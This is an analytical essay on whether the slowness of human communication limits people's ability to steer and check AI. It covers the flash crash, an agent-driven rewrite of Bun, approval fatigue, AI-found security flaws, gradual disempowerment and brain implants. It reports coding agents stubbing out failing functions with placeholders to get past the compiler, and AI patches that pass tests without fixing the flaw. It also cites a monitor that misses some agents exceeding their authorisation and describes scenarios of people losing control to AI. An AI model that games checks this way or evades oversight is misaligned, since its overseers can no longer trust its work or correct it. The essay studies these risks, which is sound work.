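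The regulators traced the crash to a large investor that wanted to sell 75,000 E-minis, which are futures contracts tied to the S&P 500 share index. The investor set its program to sell at a rate of 9 percent of the market's trading volume over the previous minute, regardless of price or time. The program took about 20 minutes, while an earlier sale, in which people entered some of the orders by hand, had taken more than five hours.

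The program's rule created a feedback loop. Fast trading firms bought some of the contracts and quickly resold them, largely to each other. FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators* quotes the finding that these firms passed more than 27,000 contracts among themselves in 14 seconds. The extra trading made the market look busy, so the program sold faster, even though few buyers were keeping the contracts. By 2:45:28 p.m., buy orders had fallen to less than 1 percent of their level at the start of the day, according to the official report, as quoted in *The Flash Crash*.

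At that second, an automatic rule stopped E-mini trading for five seconds. The price stopped falling and then rallied. CME Group, which runs the exchange, later testified that share prices kept falling steeply because the stock market had no such rule. CME had an interest in crediting its own safeguard, but the timing and the contrast with shares support its account.

An average reader reads about 20 words in five seconds, so nobody worked out during the pause what was wrong. People had made the important decision earlier, when they chose the conditions for stopping. CME Group's *Velocity Logic* describes a similar rule, which can suspend trading when a price moves too far within a set time. US stock exchanges now also halt all trading for 15 minutes, long enough for people to think, if the S&P 500 falls 7 percent in a day. This happened four times in March 2020.

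The investor could also have controlled the sale in advance by setting a minimum price. Choosing one from 1,000 possible levels would have taken about 10 bits, which an expert typist can convey in a second. A faster connection to the program would not have helped an investor who didn't foresee the need for a limit.

Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues concluded in *The Flash Crash*, a presentation of research partly by CFTC economists, that fast traders did not cause the crash. A program following a simple human instruction set it off, and the market then responded too quickly for people to intervene.

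Smaller price jumps can be over before anyone notices them. In *Abrupt rise of new machine ecology beyond human response time* (2013), Neil Johnson and colleagues identified 18,520 sudden crashes and spikes in US share prices between 2006 and 2011. They reported that the market behaved differently at timescales below about 650 milliseconds for crashes and 950 for spikes, and argued that only machines were interacting at those speeds. Nobody could have stepped in partway through jumps this fast, but their speed doesn't prove that machines caused them. A person can also move a price in milliseconds by sending one large order that uses up all the nearby offers.

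People could still repair some of the damage. After the Flash Crash, exchanges cancelled more than 20,000 trades made at prices at least 60 percent above or below those of moments earlier. People can't reverse the leak of a password in the same way.

### A program too long to read

When Jarred Sumner had AI agents translate Bun, a tool for running JavaScript programs, from the programming language Zig to Rust, the problem was reading rather than reacting. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) explains that he wanted Rust's compiler, the software that turns code into a working program, to catch memory errors that had been causing crashes. The work took 11 days in May 2026. Sumner created Bun and works for Anthropic, which owns Bun and makes the Claude models he used.

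The old code had 535,496 lines. At ten words a line and 240 words a minute, reading it once would take about 370 hours, more than the 264 hours in 11 days. At their peak, the agents wrote 1,300 lines a minute, more than 50 times as fast as Sumner could have read them.

He relied mainly on tests. Bun already had a set that made more than a million checks on its behaviour. The tests were written in a third language, so he could run them on both the old and new versions. Before accepting the new code, he confirmed that the tests were running and that the agents had not skipped any.

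Each agent that wrote code had at least two AI reviewers. They saw the proposed change but not the agent's reasoning, and they had instructions to assume that the code was wrong. In one case, a reviewer noticed that code the compiler had accepted would release the same memory twice.

When something went wrong, Sumner usually changed the agents' instructions instead of correcting the code himself. For example, when functions wouldn't compile, the agents started replacing them with empty placeholders and writing long comments to justify the workarounds. He told the reviewers to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph of explanation, and the problem stopped within a few hours.

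Sumner did read some of the agents' output, and he spent about three hours discussing translation rules with Claude before any code was written. If he had talked nonstop for those three hours, at 13 bits per second, he would have conveyed about 140,000 bits. The agents wrote 690 million tokens, or nearly three billion bits at four bits per token. He could get so much work from so few instructions because the old program already specified, in detail, what the new one should do.

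The agents spent much longer fixing the code than writing it. According to Sumner's record of changes, they added about 758,000 lines in nine hours on May 4, but none of it worked yet. They spent most of the next ten days fixing compiler errors and failed tests, with about 64 agents running at once.

The new version introduced 19 known bugs in things that had worked before, and Sumner's team fixed them all. Most came from code that looked the same in both languages but behaved differently. Willison (2026) found evidence in July that the Rust version was running on millions of devices. Sumner estimates that three engineers who knew the code well would have needed about a year to do the same work by hand.

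He therefore kept pace well enough to steer the project, though not to understand every line. But this approach suits translation unusually well. Someone building a new program has no earlier version to compare it with, and may not know which tests to write until people start using it.

### Approving what an agent does

Most people work with coding agents in much shorter rounds than Sumner did. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, asks for permission by default before it runs a command or changes a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users approve 93 percent of these requests. The average information in each answer is therefore:

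0.93 × log₂(1/0.93) + 0.07 × log₂(1/0.07) ≈ 0.37 bits

A faster way to send a third of a bit would save almost no time, because the time goes into working out whether to say no. People who have already clicked "approve" dozens of times tend to stop doing that carefully, which Anthropic calls "approval fatigue".

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that new users let Claude Code act without any approval in about 20 percent of sessions, while people who had used it for 750 sessions did so in more than 40 percent. But the experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 percent of turns compared with 5 percent for new users. A turn is the work an agent does before it stops or a person interrupts it. Experienced users seem to have stopped checking each step and instead watch the work and step in when it goes wrong.

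Half of all turns lasted less than about 45 seconds. The longest one in a thousand lasted at least 45 minutes by January 2026, up from less than 25 minutes three months earlier. People interrupted most often to supply missing technical context or a correction, which accounted for 32 percent of interruptions. In another 17 percent, they thought the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much.

Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), a later analysis of about 400,000 coding sessions, found that each prompt led on average to about ten actions and 2,400 words of output, which would take ten minutes to read. People made about 70 percent of the decisions on what to do but only 20 percent of those on how to do it.

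Experts got much more out of each prompt than novices did. A typical novice's prompt produced about 600 words of output, and an expert's about 3,200. Anthropic could verify success, for example through passing tests, in 15 percent of novices' sessions and 28 to 33 percent of sessions by people with at least intermediate expertise. This suggests that knowing what to ask for matters more than asking quickly. But Claude rated each user's expertise from the conversation itself, partly by whether the user corrected Claude or Claude corrected the user, so some users may have looked more expert because their sessions were going well.

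Software can also take over the approvals. Anthropic built a system that judges each risky action in place of the user. In tests, it wrongly blocked 0.4 percent of 10,000 ordinary actions, but it missed 17 percent of 52 real cases of an agent exceeding what its user had authorised. Anthropic advises against using it to replace careful human review of high-stakes systems. Anthropic did not test how many of the 52 cases a tired person would have caught, which is the relevant comparison for people who approve almost everything.

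### Separate limits on instructing and checking

Loosmore (2026), in *Leverage Laws*, offers a way to work out when faster communication would help. Stan Loosmore defines a person's leverage on a task as:

leverage = hours of human work saved ÷ hours of human time spent planning, answering the agent's questions and reviewing the result

Someone who spends one hour on these three things to save eight hours of work has a leverage of eight. Loosmore then divides each exchange into what the person tells the agent and what the agent tells the person, because each direction has its own maximum speed:

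time = bits sent ÷ sending rate + bits received ÷ receiving rate

Suppose planning a task means telling the agent 8,000 bits at 13 bits per second and reading 2,000 bits at 20 bits per second. That takes about 12 minutes, and talking twice as fast would cut it to about 7. If reviewing the result means reading 9,000 bits and telling the agent 1,000 at the same speeds, it takes almost 9 minutes, and talking twice as fast would save only about 40 seconds. A better display would help more with the review, since people can take in a good chart faster than a written description of the same data.

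The framework also supplies a mechanism missing from Musk's argument. Loosmore expects an agent that knows its user well to need fewer questions, and automated checks to take over reviewing. Planning can't disappear, because every task contains something the agent couldn't have known. In the long run, the speed at which people can say what they want would then limit the leverage for each task.

That conclusion depends on human review shrinking to almost nothing, which it had not done by late 2026. The limit also applies only to new tasks, since someone who asks for the same report every Monday has to explain it only once. And a person's planning time includes deciding what they want. A couple may take three weeks to choose a kitchen and one minute to tell the builder. Loosmore allows for such delays with a multiplier for each stage but does not measure them.

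*Leverage Laws* is a theoretical framework, and Loosmore proposes an experiment to test it. Researchers would give people a faster way to instruct an agent, such as dictation, and separately a better way to see its results, then measure which parts of the work got shorter. If both changes saved about the same proportion of time at every stage, the distinction between the two limits would be wrong.

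### More findings than people can check

Security researchers face the reviewing problem on a large scale. In April 2026, Anthropic launched Project Glasswing, in which its partners and staff use Claude models to find security flaws in important software. By November 2, Claude had flagged 37,966 "candidates", or possible flaws, in open-source projects, whose code anyone can read and reuse. Anthropic (2026) counts candidates before anyone has assessed them, so many may not be real flaws.

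Few of the candidate security flaws that Anthropic's Glasswing found had a recorded fix. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) reports that Anthropic's public list showed 217 flaws as fixed and another 4,866 as reported to the software's maintainers. *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (VulnCheck, 2026) reports that the number of candidate flaws had grown by almost 12,000 in the previous two months, while the number of fixes had grown by 15.

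The backlog is real, but those figures exaggerate it. Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, compared them with Anthropic's dashboard and found that maintainers had released fixes for 629 of the 5,087 flaws reported to them, or about one in eight. VulnCheck had counted only the 217 marked "fixed" on the list. Cornelißen also notes that VulnCheck sells data about software flaws, which may explain its harsh tone.

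Checking reports, rather than reading them, slowed maintainers down. In May, Daniel Stenberg, who leads the data-transfer program curl, described five reports that arrived as "confirmed" flaws. Reading five reports takes minutes, but checking these took hours, and only one was a real flaw, of low severity. Of 34 later reports on curl, the project rejected 19, confirmed six as low severity and had nine still to assess. Anthropic, too, described itself in October as "bottlenecked on our human capacity to validate these findings". By then it had already sent almost 5,000 unchecked reports to maintainers who asked for them, leaving the checking to the people who also have to make the repairs.

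Organisations with more staff have moved faster. In May, Anthropic reported that Oracle was finding and fixing flaws several times faster than before, and that one Palo Alto Networks release had more than five times the usual number of patches. Verifying findings before reporting them can also help. Cornelißen runs a much smaller project that does this and includes evidence with each report, and maintainers have fixed 80 percent of its 120 findings. Some of that success may come from choosing easier projects or flaws.

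AI systems can also write repairs, but someone has to check those too. In *Frontier Models' Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet asked ChatGPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 to fix six serious and complex flaws. They counted a repair as successful only if it closed every known way to exploit the flaw and didn't wrongly change how the program behaved. Both models had a low success rate. Some of their repairs passed the available tests without removing the underlying cause, which is a danger for anyone who relies on tests as heavily as Sumner did. Newer models have since replaced both and may do better.

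Science may be heading for a similar backlog. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026), based on conversations with ten of the company's researchers and engineers, calls validation the new bottleneck in science and predicts a wave of AI-generated ideas that someone will have to test.

A long list of untested ideas can be useful, since a scientist with 50 ideas can pick a better one to test than a scientist with five. But choosing well takes judgment, and testing takes time that a faster connection to a computer wouldn't save. If cells need a week to grow, the experiment takes at least a week, no matter how quickly the scientist can describe it.

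### Whether people improve the result

These backlogs would matter less if machines could do the checking alone. In *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (2024), Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone combined the results of 106 experiments to compare people and AI working together with each working alone. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone, but worse than the better of the two alone. The losses were concentrated in tasks that involved making decisions, while tasks that involved creating something showed more promise.

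In one of the experiments, participants had to spot fake hotel reviews. People alone were right 55 percent of the time, the AI alone 73 percent, and people with the AI's help 69 percent. Slow communication can't explain this result, because the AI's advice and the person's answer were each a single bit, fake or real. People with the AI's help did worse than the AI alone because they couldn't tell when to overrule it. In another experiment, on identifying birds, people alone scored 81 percent, the AI alone 73 percent, and the two together 90 percent. The people in that experiment knew enough about birds to recognise many of the AI's mistakes.

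The experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues combined date from 2020 to 2023, so they are weak evidence of what current systems can do. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), of the research organisation METR, tested newer tools on real work in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*. They had 16 experienced developers complete 246 tasks on software they knew well, and randomly allowed or barred AI for each one. The developers took 19 percent longer with AI, although afterwards they believed it had made them about 20 percent faster. They accepted fewer than 44 percent of the AI's suggestions, so they spent time reading, testing and correcting code they then threw away.

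That result no longer reflects how much AI helps. When METR repeated the study with newer tools, early results in 2026 suggested a speed-up. METR could not tell how large it was, partly because many developers were no longer willing to do some tasks without AI, and those may have been the tasks where AI helped most.

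## Whether slow communication leaves people behind when AI is friendly

People communicate at roughly 10 bits per second, while AI systems write tens of times faster and read thousands of times faster. Whether people fall behind depends on what they are trying to do. If they want to steer a friendly AI or get something from it, the length of their message depends on how uncertain the AI is about their wishes, and hardly at all on how much work the AI then does.

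### How many bits a wish takes

Suppose an AI agent could organise someone's move to another city in a million ways, with different flats, dates and removal firms. If the agent thinks the person is equally likely to want any of them, the person needs about 20 bits (log₂ 1,000,000) to tell it which one they want. At 10 bits per second, that takes two seconds. The message is the same length whether the agent takes a minute or a month to carry out the plan.

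More generally, the person has to send log₂(1/p) bits, where p is the probability the agent gave to the right plan. If the agent gives its best guess even odds, then half the time the person only has to say yes, which takes one bit. The other half of the time, the person has to say no and pick from the remaining plans, which takes about 21 bits in all. The average is 11 bits, or about one second.

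A more capable agent may consider more plans, but each doubling of their number adds only one bit to the message a person needs to send to choose among them. Choosing among a trillion plans takes about 40 bits, or four seconds at 10 bits per second. An agent that knows the person well also starts with a better guess, so greater ability can make the message shorter. Musk gave a related example on the Lex Fridman Podcast, where he said that a phone's biggest problem is working out what its owner wants and that this is why phones have autocomplete. He blamed slow human output, but autocomplete saves time by improving the phone's guesses, even if the owner types no faster.

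Two seconds is a minimum, since it assumes that the person and the agent share a code with a short name for every plan. More realistically, the agent would ask 20 yes-or-no questions, each halving the possibilities. At 12 words a question, the person would spend about a minute reading, plus time to think. A faster way to answer would save very little of that time.

Steering also takes little information. A voter choosing among four candidates conveys at most two bits every few years, yet an election can replace a government. An order to stop takes one bit, and people can set the conditions for stopping in advance, as stock exchanges do with trading halts. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that people routinely delegate decisions while keeping the ability to change the objectives, the rules and who has authority. The danger it describes is losing that ability permanently.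 A person could rewrite an agent's objectives in a few hundred bits, provided the agent still accepted the change.

### Where a short message fails

People often don't know what they want until they understand the options. A patient who chooses between surgery and radiotherapy conveys one bit, but may need weeks to learn about the side effects and decide which ones they would rather risk. An AI could predict the choice from what similar patients chose, but it would be predicting an opinion the patient had not yet formed. A clearer explanation might help the patient form that opinion sooner, but a faster way to announce the decision would not.

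Some wishes are also hard to put into words. A customer at the hairdresser's may be unable to describe the cut they want but recognise it in a photograph. Pointing to one of eight photographs conveys up to three bits. This works because a photograph shows roughly what the customer will get. A change such as moving abroad or abolishing cash is much harder to preview.

A more serious problem is that the agent may guess wrong without the person noticing. If the agent had given the right plan a one-in-a-thousand chance, the person could correct it with just 10 bits, which would take one second. But the agent has little reason to ask when it is confident in the wrong plan, and someone happy with the result has no reason to complain.

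*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) reviews evidence that people can be happy with bad results. Flattering AI models endorse users' actions more often than human judges would, yet people prefer them to less flattering models and trust them more. Other researchers found that users favourably rated real conversations with Claude in which their beliefs, values or actions drifted away from reality. Developers commonly train models on human feedback, so ratings like these could reinforce such mistakes.

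Delegation may also make people worse at noticing problems. In 1983, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued that the more an automated industrial system can do, the less practice its operators get, so they are least prepared when it fails and they have to take over. Mitchell and colleagues apply her argument to AI. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) warns of a future in which people can delegate work but can't accurately judge the outcome. It adds that junior staff might never develop that judgment if AI does the routine work they would have learned from. Experiments have not yet shown how far this will go, but the risk exists even with a perfectly obedient agent, no matter how fast its user can type.

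### Trusting a result without reading it

Slow communication limits people's ability to understand AI more than their ability to steer it, because they have to take in much more information than they send. In some cases, though, they can rely on a result without following how the AI reached it.

On November 23, 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI released separate AI-written proofs of VP ≠ VNP, a conjecture that the computer scientist Leslie Valiant made in 1979. It concerns two quantities that people can calculate from a square table of numbers. For a table with *a* and *b* in the top row and *c* and *d* in the bottom row, they are:

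determinant = ad − bc

permanent = ad + bc

The formulas have many more terms for larger tables, about 2.4 billion billion each for a table with 20 rows and 20 columns. Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026) explains that the permanent differs from the determinant only in having no minus signs. A standard shortcut gives the determinant in a few thousand steps, but nobody had found a comparable one for the permanent.

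The proofs show that no such shortcut exists, because any method using only additions and multiplications needs a number of steps that grows faster than any fixed power of the table's size. For a table with *n* rows, Anthropic's proof puts the minimum at roughly 2 to the power of (log n)^(4/3), ignoring a constant in the exponent. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) writes in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* that OpenAI's bound is slightly lower, with 5/4 in place of 4/3.

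Both companies also wrote their proofs in the language of Lean, a program that checks whether each step follows from the previous ones. 新智元's *黎曼猜想之后，代数版P≠NP证明了* (2026) reports that Anthropic's version has 73,000 lines and OpenAI's 440,000. At ten words a line, an average reader would need about 50 hours to read the first and 300 to read the second, and much longer to understand them. Because Lean checks the steps, people can know that the conjecture is true without reading either version.

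People still have to read a theorem's definitions and assumptions. Lean can confirm that the theorem follows from them, but not that they are the ones people had in mind. If someone had defined the permanent incorrectly, Lean could accept a valid proof about the wrong quantity. Checking the definitions takes far less reading than checking the proof, so a person can concentrate on whether the AI answered the right question.

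People can trust a result without understanding it, as mathematicians had discovered a few weeks earlier. On October 6, OpenAI released 372 mathematical results, some with Lean proofs. Aaronson (2026) wrote the next day in *The Mathocalypse* that people apparently understood almost none of the proofs yet. One of them settled the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns how closely computers can approximate the best solution to certain hard problems. Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, found the paper impossible to read without AI help. It relied on earlier work without explaining why that work applied, and its important claims were scattered across many pages, so she asked an OpenAI model to put them together.

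She struggled with unfamiliar ideas and bad writing, and a faster connection to the text would not have fixed either. In *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition*, Henry Yuen describes a similar experience with an AI proof that went beyond a theorem he published in 2016. He presumed the proof was correct, partly because he had heard there was a Lean version, but expected to need time to digest it. An engineer who only wants to use a theorem can rely on it immediately, but a mathematician who wants to know why it is true still needs time to understand it.

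### Why most decisions have no checker

Lean works because a theorem is an exact statement and each step of a proof either follows the rules or doesn't. Some practical problems are also easier to check than to solve. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* gives the example of splitting a large number into prime factors, which is hard, though anyone can check the answer by multiplying the factors. Software can confirm that a school timetable never puts a teacher in two rooms at once.

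Software can't confirm that a school timetable is good. Teachers might want fewer gaps between lessons while parents want an earlier finish, and neither group is making a mistake that a program could find. Other decisions depend on facts that nobody can know in time. It may take 30 years to learn whether a pension plan was wise, and even then nobody can observe how the alternative would have turned out.

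Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) model this problem economically in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*. In their model, the cost of automating a task falls as computing gets cheaper and knowledge accumulates, but the cost of checking the result depends on human time and on how long feedback takes. They note that the first popular AI products produced things people could check in seconds, such as chat replies, images and short pieces of code. The model predicts that as agents take on longer tasks with more at stake, more work will be cheap to automate but too expensive to check. A company may then profit from using that work unchecked while other people bear much of the risk.

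Using a second AI to check the first would lower the cost of checking, but Catalini and colleagues warn that both may miss the same errors. Lean avoids this problem because it applies fixed rules instead of judging whether an argument looks convincing. The prediction by Catalini and colleagues is therefore strongest in fields such as politics and child-rearing, where people can't write down exactly what counts as correct, and weakest in fields where they can.

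### Whether a slow partner is worth waiting for

Speed matters more when people want to contribute to an AI's work. Suppose a project has 100 steps that take an AI one minute each, and getting advice from a person takes ten minutes. The AI would finish alone in 100 minutes. Asking for advice at every step would extend that to 1,100 minutes, but asking at only three steps would extend it to 130. The delay is a strong reason to leave the person out of most of the work, though not all of it.

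A faster connection would hardly change this. A 15-word answer carries about 90 bits and takes nine seconds to convey at 10 bits per second. The person spends the rest of the ten minutes noticing the question, reading the background and thinking. Even if they could transmit the answer instantly, each consultation would still take nine minutes and 51 seconds.

Whether people's advice is useful to AI matters more than how quickly they can give it. Moshkovitz imagined a future that would be wonderful for mathematicians with vision or creative ideas, because AI could help check their ideas and carry them out. That depends on mathematicians having ideas that the AI lacks. People also need to know when to overrule the AI, and those who used AI to help judge whether hotel reviews were fake often didn't.

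### Boredom, trees and the "source of will"

Musk's argument that people will fall behind even a friendly AI also relies on an assumption about what the AI would want. When he said that an AI would get bored waiting for people to speak, he assumed that it would lose something by waiting, that it would mind, and that it would act on the feeling.

Today's language models lose almost nothing by waiting for people. While a user thinks about a reply, the model does no computing for that conversation, and the chips can serve other people, much as Licklider proposed for shared computers in 1960. An AI that ran continuously could also do other work in the meantime. Boredom is useful to people partly because they can do only one thing at a time, so a dull conversation keeps them from something better. A system that can run a thousand copies of itself loses little if one of them waits. Speed alone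 would not make an AI bored, just as it doesn't make a pocket calculator bored, though training might still produce something like boredom in a future AI.

The comparison with trees has a similar gap, because how people treat other living things depends much more on what people value than on how fast those things communicate. People cut down some trees for timber and protect others, such as giant sequoias, although none of them can talk. They also poison wasps, even though wasps are quick. A newborn's cry may convey only two bits, enough to distinguish hunger, tiredness, pain and a wet nappy, yet most parents try very hard to work out which it is.

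The tree comparison shows that the word "benign" is ambiguous, since it can describe an AI that means people no harm but is indifferent to them. People mean most trees no harm and still build roads through forests, and an indifferent AI might treat people the same way. But even if a forest could explain its needs in perfect detail, people might still build the road, because they aren't building it out of ignorance of those needs.

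Musk also gave a better version of the comparison, in which the listener cares. On the Lex Fridman Podcast, he imagined someone who wants to make a plant happy but has little information because "it's not saying a lot". More information would help, but gardeners manage fairly well by looking for drooping leaves and knowing what the species needs. People's wishes vary far more than plants' needs, but people also leave much more evidence of what they want in what they say, buy and complain about.

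In the same interview, Musk gave a reason to doubt that slow communication matters. He said the cortex is much smarter than the limbic system but works largely to satisfy it, and that phones and computers now work for both. People might likewise remain a "source of will" for a benign AI. If he is right, a simple system can direct a much smarter one without matching its speed, and premise 4 fails for *getting what one wants*.

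The analogy shows that such an arrangement is possible, not that AI will adopt it. The cortex depends on the same body as the limbic system, so it can't function for long if hunger goes unmet, but an AI could keep functioning while its user starved. Satisfying the limbic system is also a poor substitute for giving people what they want. For example, a cigarette satisfies the craving of a smoker who wants to quit. Fridman objected that people also have wider aims, such as relieving suffering, and that a group's will is more complex than its members'.

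By July 2026, Musk seemed to expect people to do well without being in charge. In The Economist's *Elon Musk on AI* (2026), he predicted that humans would no longer be in control in ten years, but also that there would be an "age of amazing abundance". People would then live much like the house cat in his 2016 talk, which gets what it wants but doesn't make the decisions.

### When competitors don't wait

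A better case for premise 4 rests on competition and doesn't assume that machines are bored or indifferent. Suppose two insurers use equally friendly AI systems to assess claims. One has its staff approve every payment, which takes a day, and the other pays within a minute. If customers prefer the faster insurer, the first may have to drop the approvals, even if everyone there thinks they are a good idea. An army that waits for an officer to approve its response to each drone may face the same pressure from an enemy that doesn't wait.

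Kulveit et al. (2025), in *Position*, develop a broader form of this argument, which they call *gradual disempowerment*. Companies and governments have served people's interests partly because they needed people to work, fight, pay taxes and buy things. If AI can fill most of these roles more cheaply or better, institutions have less reason to look after people. Changes in one area can also speed up changes in another. For example, a company with few human employees might use its wealth to influence politics and culture. Kulveit et al. argue that people could permanently lose their influence this way even if no AI seeks power and there is no sudden takeover.

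*thoughts on gradual disempowerment*, a critique on the AI safety research site Alignment Forum, replies that competition gives people a reason to stop making decisions but not to give up what they own. An owner who let AI systems run a business without checking in would lose no time to competitors. All income would go to the people who own capital if AI systems earn no wages, and governments could tax those wages if they do. It therefore expects power to become concentrated in a small group, and guesses that everyone losing power despite well-aligned AI is about ten times less likely than either that concentration or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

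It also questions whether handing over decisions is bad. If an aligned AI is wiser and better informed than people are, letting it decide could give them more of what they want, just as a ten-year-old is usually better off if an adult makes the big decisions. On this view, people could understand and contribute less than the AI and still do better in the way that matters most to them.

This is much more reassuring for people with investments. Someone who has no savings and loses their job would depend on a government that no longer needed their work or taxes. Even investors rely on courts to enforce their claims. A ten-year-old has reason to trust their parents, who were once children themselves and usually love the child, but people would need other evidence that an AI deserved the same trust.

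The critique then makes the strongest case it can for total disempowerment. In this scenario, about 20 leading AI companies, in several rival blocs, sell systems that are slightly misaligned but don't seek power. Flattering products sell better than truthful ones, and users adopt beliefs that justify relying on them. People who insist on truthful AI keep some control, but over a shrinking share of the economy. People fail to correct the systems because they no longer want to hear what is wrong, not because they communicate too slowly.

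Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, also criticises gradual scenarios, but because they include feedback that makes things worse and none that would slow the process down, such as organised resistance or a change in public attitudes. Jedlička borrows an image from the historian Alex Roland, in which technology opens a door and people decide whether to walk through it. History includes many such refusals. However, striking has been one of workers' most effective ways to resist, and a strike is much weaker against an employer who can do without them.

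### Speed, cost or ability

A claims handler who is slower, more expensive and less accurate than an AI illustrates what drives people out in these scenarios. If the handler could transmit decisions instantly, the insurer would still be paying for the time spent reading and thinking, and would still get more mistakes than the AI would make. If the handler instead became more accurate than the AI but still took a day, the insurer would have a good reason to keep them for large or disputed claims and let the AI pay the small ones.

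Being slower than AI is decisive by itself mainly where a delay means losing, as in high-frequency trading or missile defence. In other work, being slower also means costing more. A claims handler who earns $60 an hour and spends 20 minutes on a claim costs the insurer $20. But if typing the decision takes 30 seconds of that time, instant communication would save only 50 cents.

Kulveit et al. mainly argue that AI will become a more competitive alternative to people in almost every role. This argument depends mostly on ability and cost. An AI that wrote no faster than a typist would still be more competitive if it made better decisions and cost less. Slow communication adds to the pressure on people, but most of that pressure would remain without it.

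### Whether rules could slow decisions down

A rule that makes everyone wait removes the advantage of moving faster. If the law required human approval for every insurance claim, no insurer would lose customers by complying. Trading halts work this way because they stop every trader on the exchange at once. Drug regulators also make companies wait years for the results of clinical trials, and a company can't get ahead in that market by skipping the trials.

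*Generative AI for trustworthy systems* (2026), an interview study of people in industry, suggests that human oversight may last longer where the law requires it than where it is voluntary. Almost all interviewees agreed that a person currently approves what AI does, but many expected people to move to a more distant supervisory role. An interviewee in defence surveillance described an exception, where national law requires a human to be responsible for lethal decisions regardless of whether the technology can act alone.

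Rules are harder to maintain between countries, because no authority can impose the same delay on all of them. *thoughts on gradual disempowerment* gives a reason for optimism: only a few countries and companies lead in AI, and they would face the same choice repeatedly, so each could punish another that broke an agreement. But they would first have to detect the violation. This is harder than monitoring missile silos by satellite, because a photograph can't show whether an officer considered a decision or just confirmed what the software recommended.

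The same difficulty arises within a country. The European Union's AI Act requires effective human oversight of high-risk systems, but Mitchell and colleagues stress that having an overseer does not guarantee reliable oversight. A tired employee who approves everything may technically comply with a rule without making any real decisions. Regulators could make this harder by requiring a minimum time for each review or by testing reviewers with deliberate errors. Airports already test screeners in a similar way by inserting images of weapons into X-ray scans.

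## Brain implants as the proposed remedy

By late 2026, brain implants had let paralysed people move a cursor about as fast as other people move a mouse, and turn attempted speech into text faster than the average person types. But nobody had used one to communicate much faster than able-bodied people do with their hands and voices. Premise 5 therefore depends on implants far better than any that exist, and on people having something to send at that speed.

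### From electrodes to words

One of the most thoroughly documented implants belongs to a man with amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), a disease that gradually paralyses people. *Long-term independent use of an intracortical brain–computer interface* (Card, Singer-Clark and colleagues, 2026) describes how he has used it at home. In 2023, when he was 45, surgeons placed 256 electrodes in the part of his motor cortex that controls speech. Wires run from his skull to computers on a cart.

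When he tries to say a sentence, the system turns it into text in four steps:

1. *Recording.* Each electrode measures the voltage around nearby nerve cells 30,000 times per second.
2. *Filtering.* Software reduces these measurements to two numbers per electrode every 20 milliseconds. One counts how often the cells fired, and the other measures the strength of the signal.
3. *Decoding.* Every 80 milliseconds, a neural network estimates which of the 39 sounds of American English he is trying to make, or whether he is silent.
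4. *Choosing words.* Language models search a vocabulary of 125,000 words for the sentence that best fits those sounds.

Moving a cursor takes a simpler decoder. Different cells fire more depending on whether a person imagines moving a hand right or left, so software can convert the pattern of firing into a direction and a speed. A separate decoder detects when the person means to click.

The signals drift from day to day, so decoders become less accurate. Users recalibrate them by attempting preset movements or words. In Scientific American's *Brain implant allows people who are paralyzed to type using their thoughts*, the neurologist Daniel Rubin compares this to tuning a musical instrument.

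### How researchers score a cursor

Researchers usually measure cursor control with a grid. The computer highlights a square at random, and the person moves the cursor there and selects it. Pandarinath, Nuyujukian and colleagues (2017), in *High performance communication by people with paralysis using an intracortical brain-computer interface*, calculate the score like this, where N is the number of squares:

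bits per second = log₂(N − 1) × (correct selections − wrong selections) ÷ seconds

Subtracting the wrong selections accounts for the time a typist would spend deleting mistakes. With eight squares and a net of one correct selection per second, the rate is 2.8 bits per second.

These bits are easy to confuse with the ones in a typist's 10 bits per second. The best participant in that trial scored 3.7 bits per second on a grid of 36 squares. With an on-screen keyboard, he typed about 39 characters a minute. That is only 0.65 bits per second, because a letter of English carries about one bit, compared with about five for a randomly chosen square.

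The score also depends on the grid. The man in the Davis trial scored 2.90 bits per second on a grid of 196 small squares but 1.67 on one with 36 larger squares. With an eye tracker, which requires no surgery, he scored 0.80 on the small squares and 2.59 on the large ones. He mostly used the eye tracker for the system's large menu buttons and the implant for his own computer.

### Neuralink's cursor records

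Noland Arbaugh, paralysed from the neck down since a 2016 accident, received Neuralink's first human implant in January 2024. He had previously operated a tablet with a stick held in his mouth. He soon reached 8 bits per second on the company's grid test, while Neuralink's engineers managed about 10 with a mouse, according to Notebookcheck.

Most of the implant's 64 threads, which carry the electrodes, then slipped out of place. Popular Science's *85% of Neuralink implant wires are already detached, says patient* reports that perhaps nine or ten threads still worked. Neuralink changed its software, and Arbaugh's scores rose above their earlier level. ElonX's *How does Neuralink measure the performance of its interface?* gives his record as 9.51 bits per second, on day 133, with about 15 percent of the electrodes active. Losing most of the electrodes had slowed him surprisingly little, which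 suggests that their number was not the main limit on his speed.

Neuralink's *PRIME Study Progress Update* on its second participant, Alex, says he could control a cursor within five minutes of connecting the implant. By January 2026, 21 people had taken part in Neuralink's trials. Tesla North's *From Paralysis to Neuroscience* (2026) puts able-bodied mouse users at 8 to 10 bits per second and reports that several participants had exceeded that range. One of them, Nick, also used his cursor to direct a robotic arm and feed himself.

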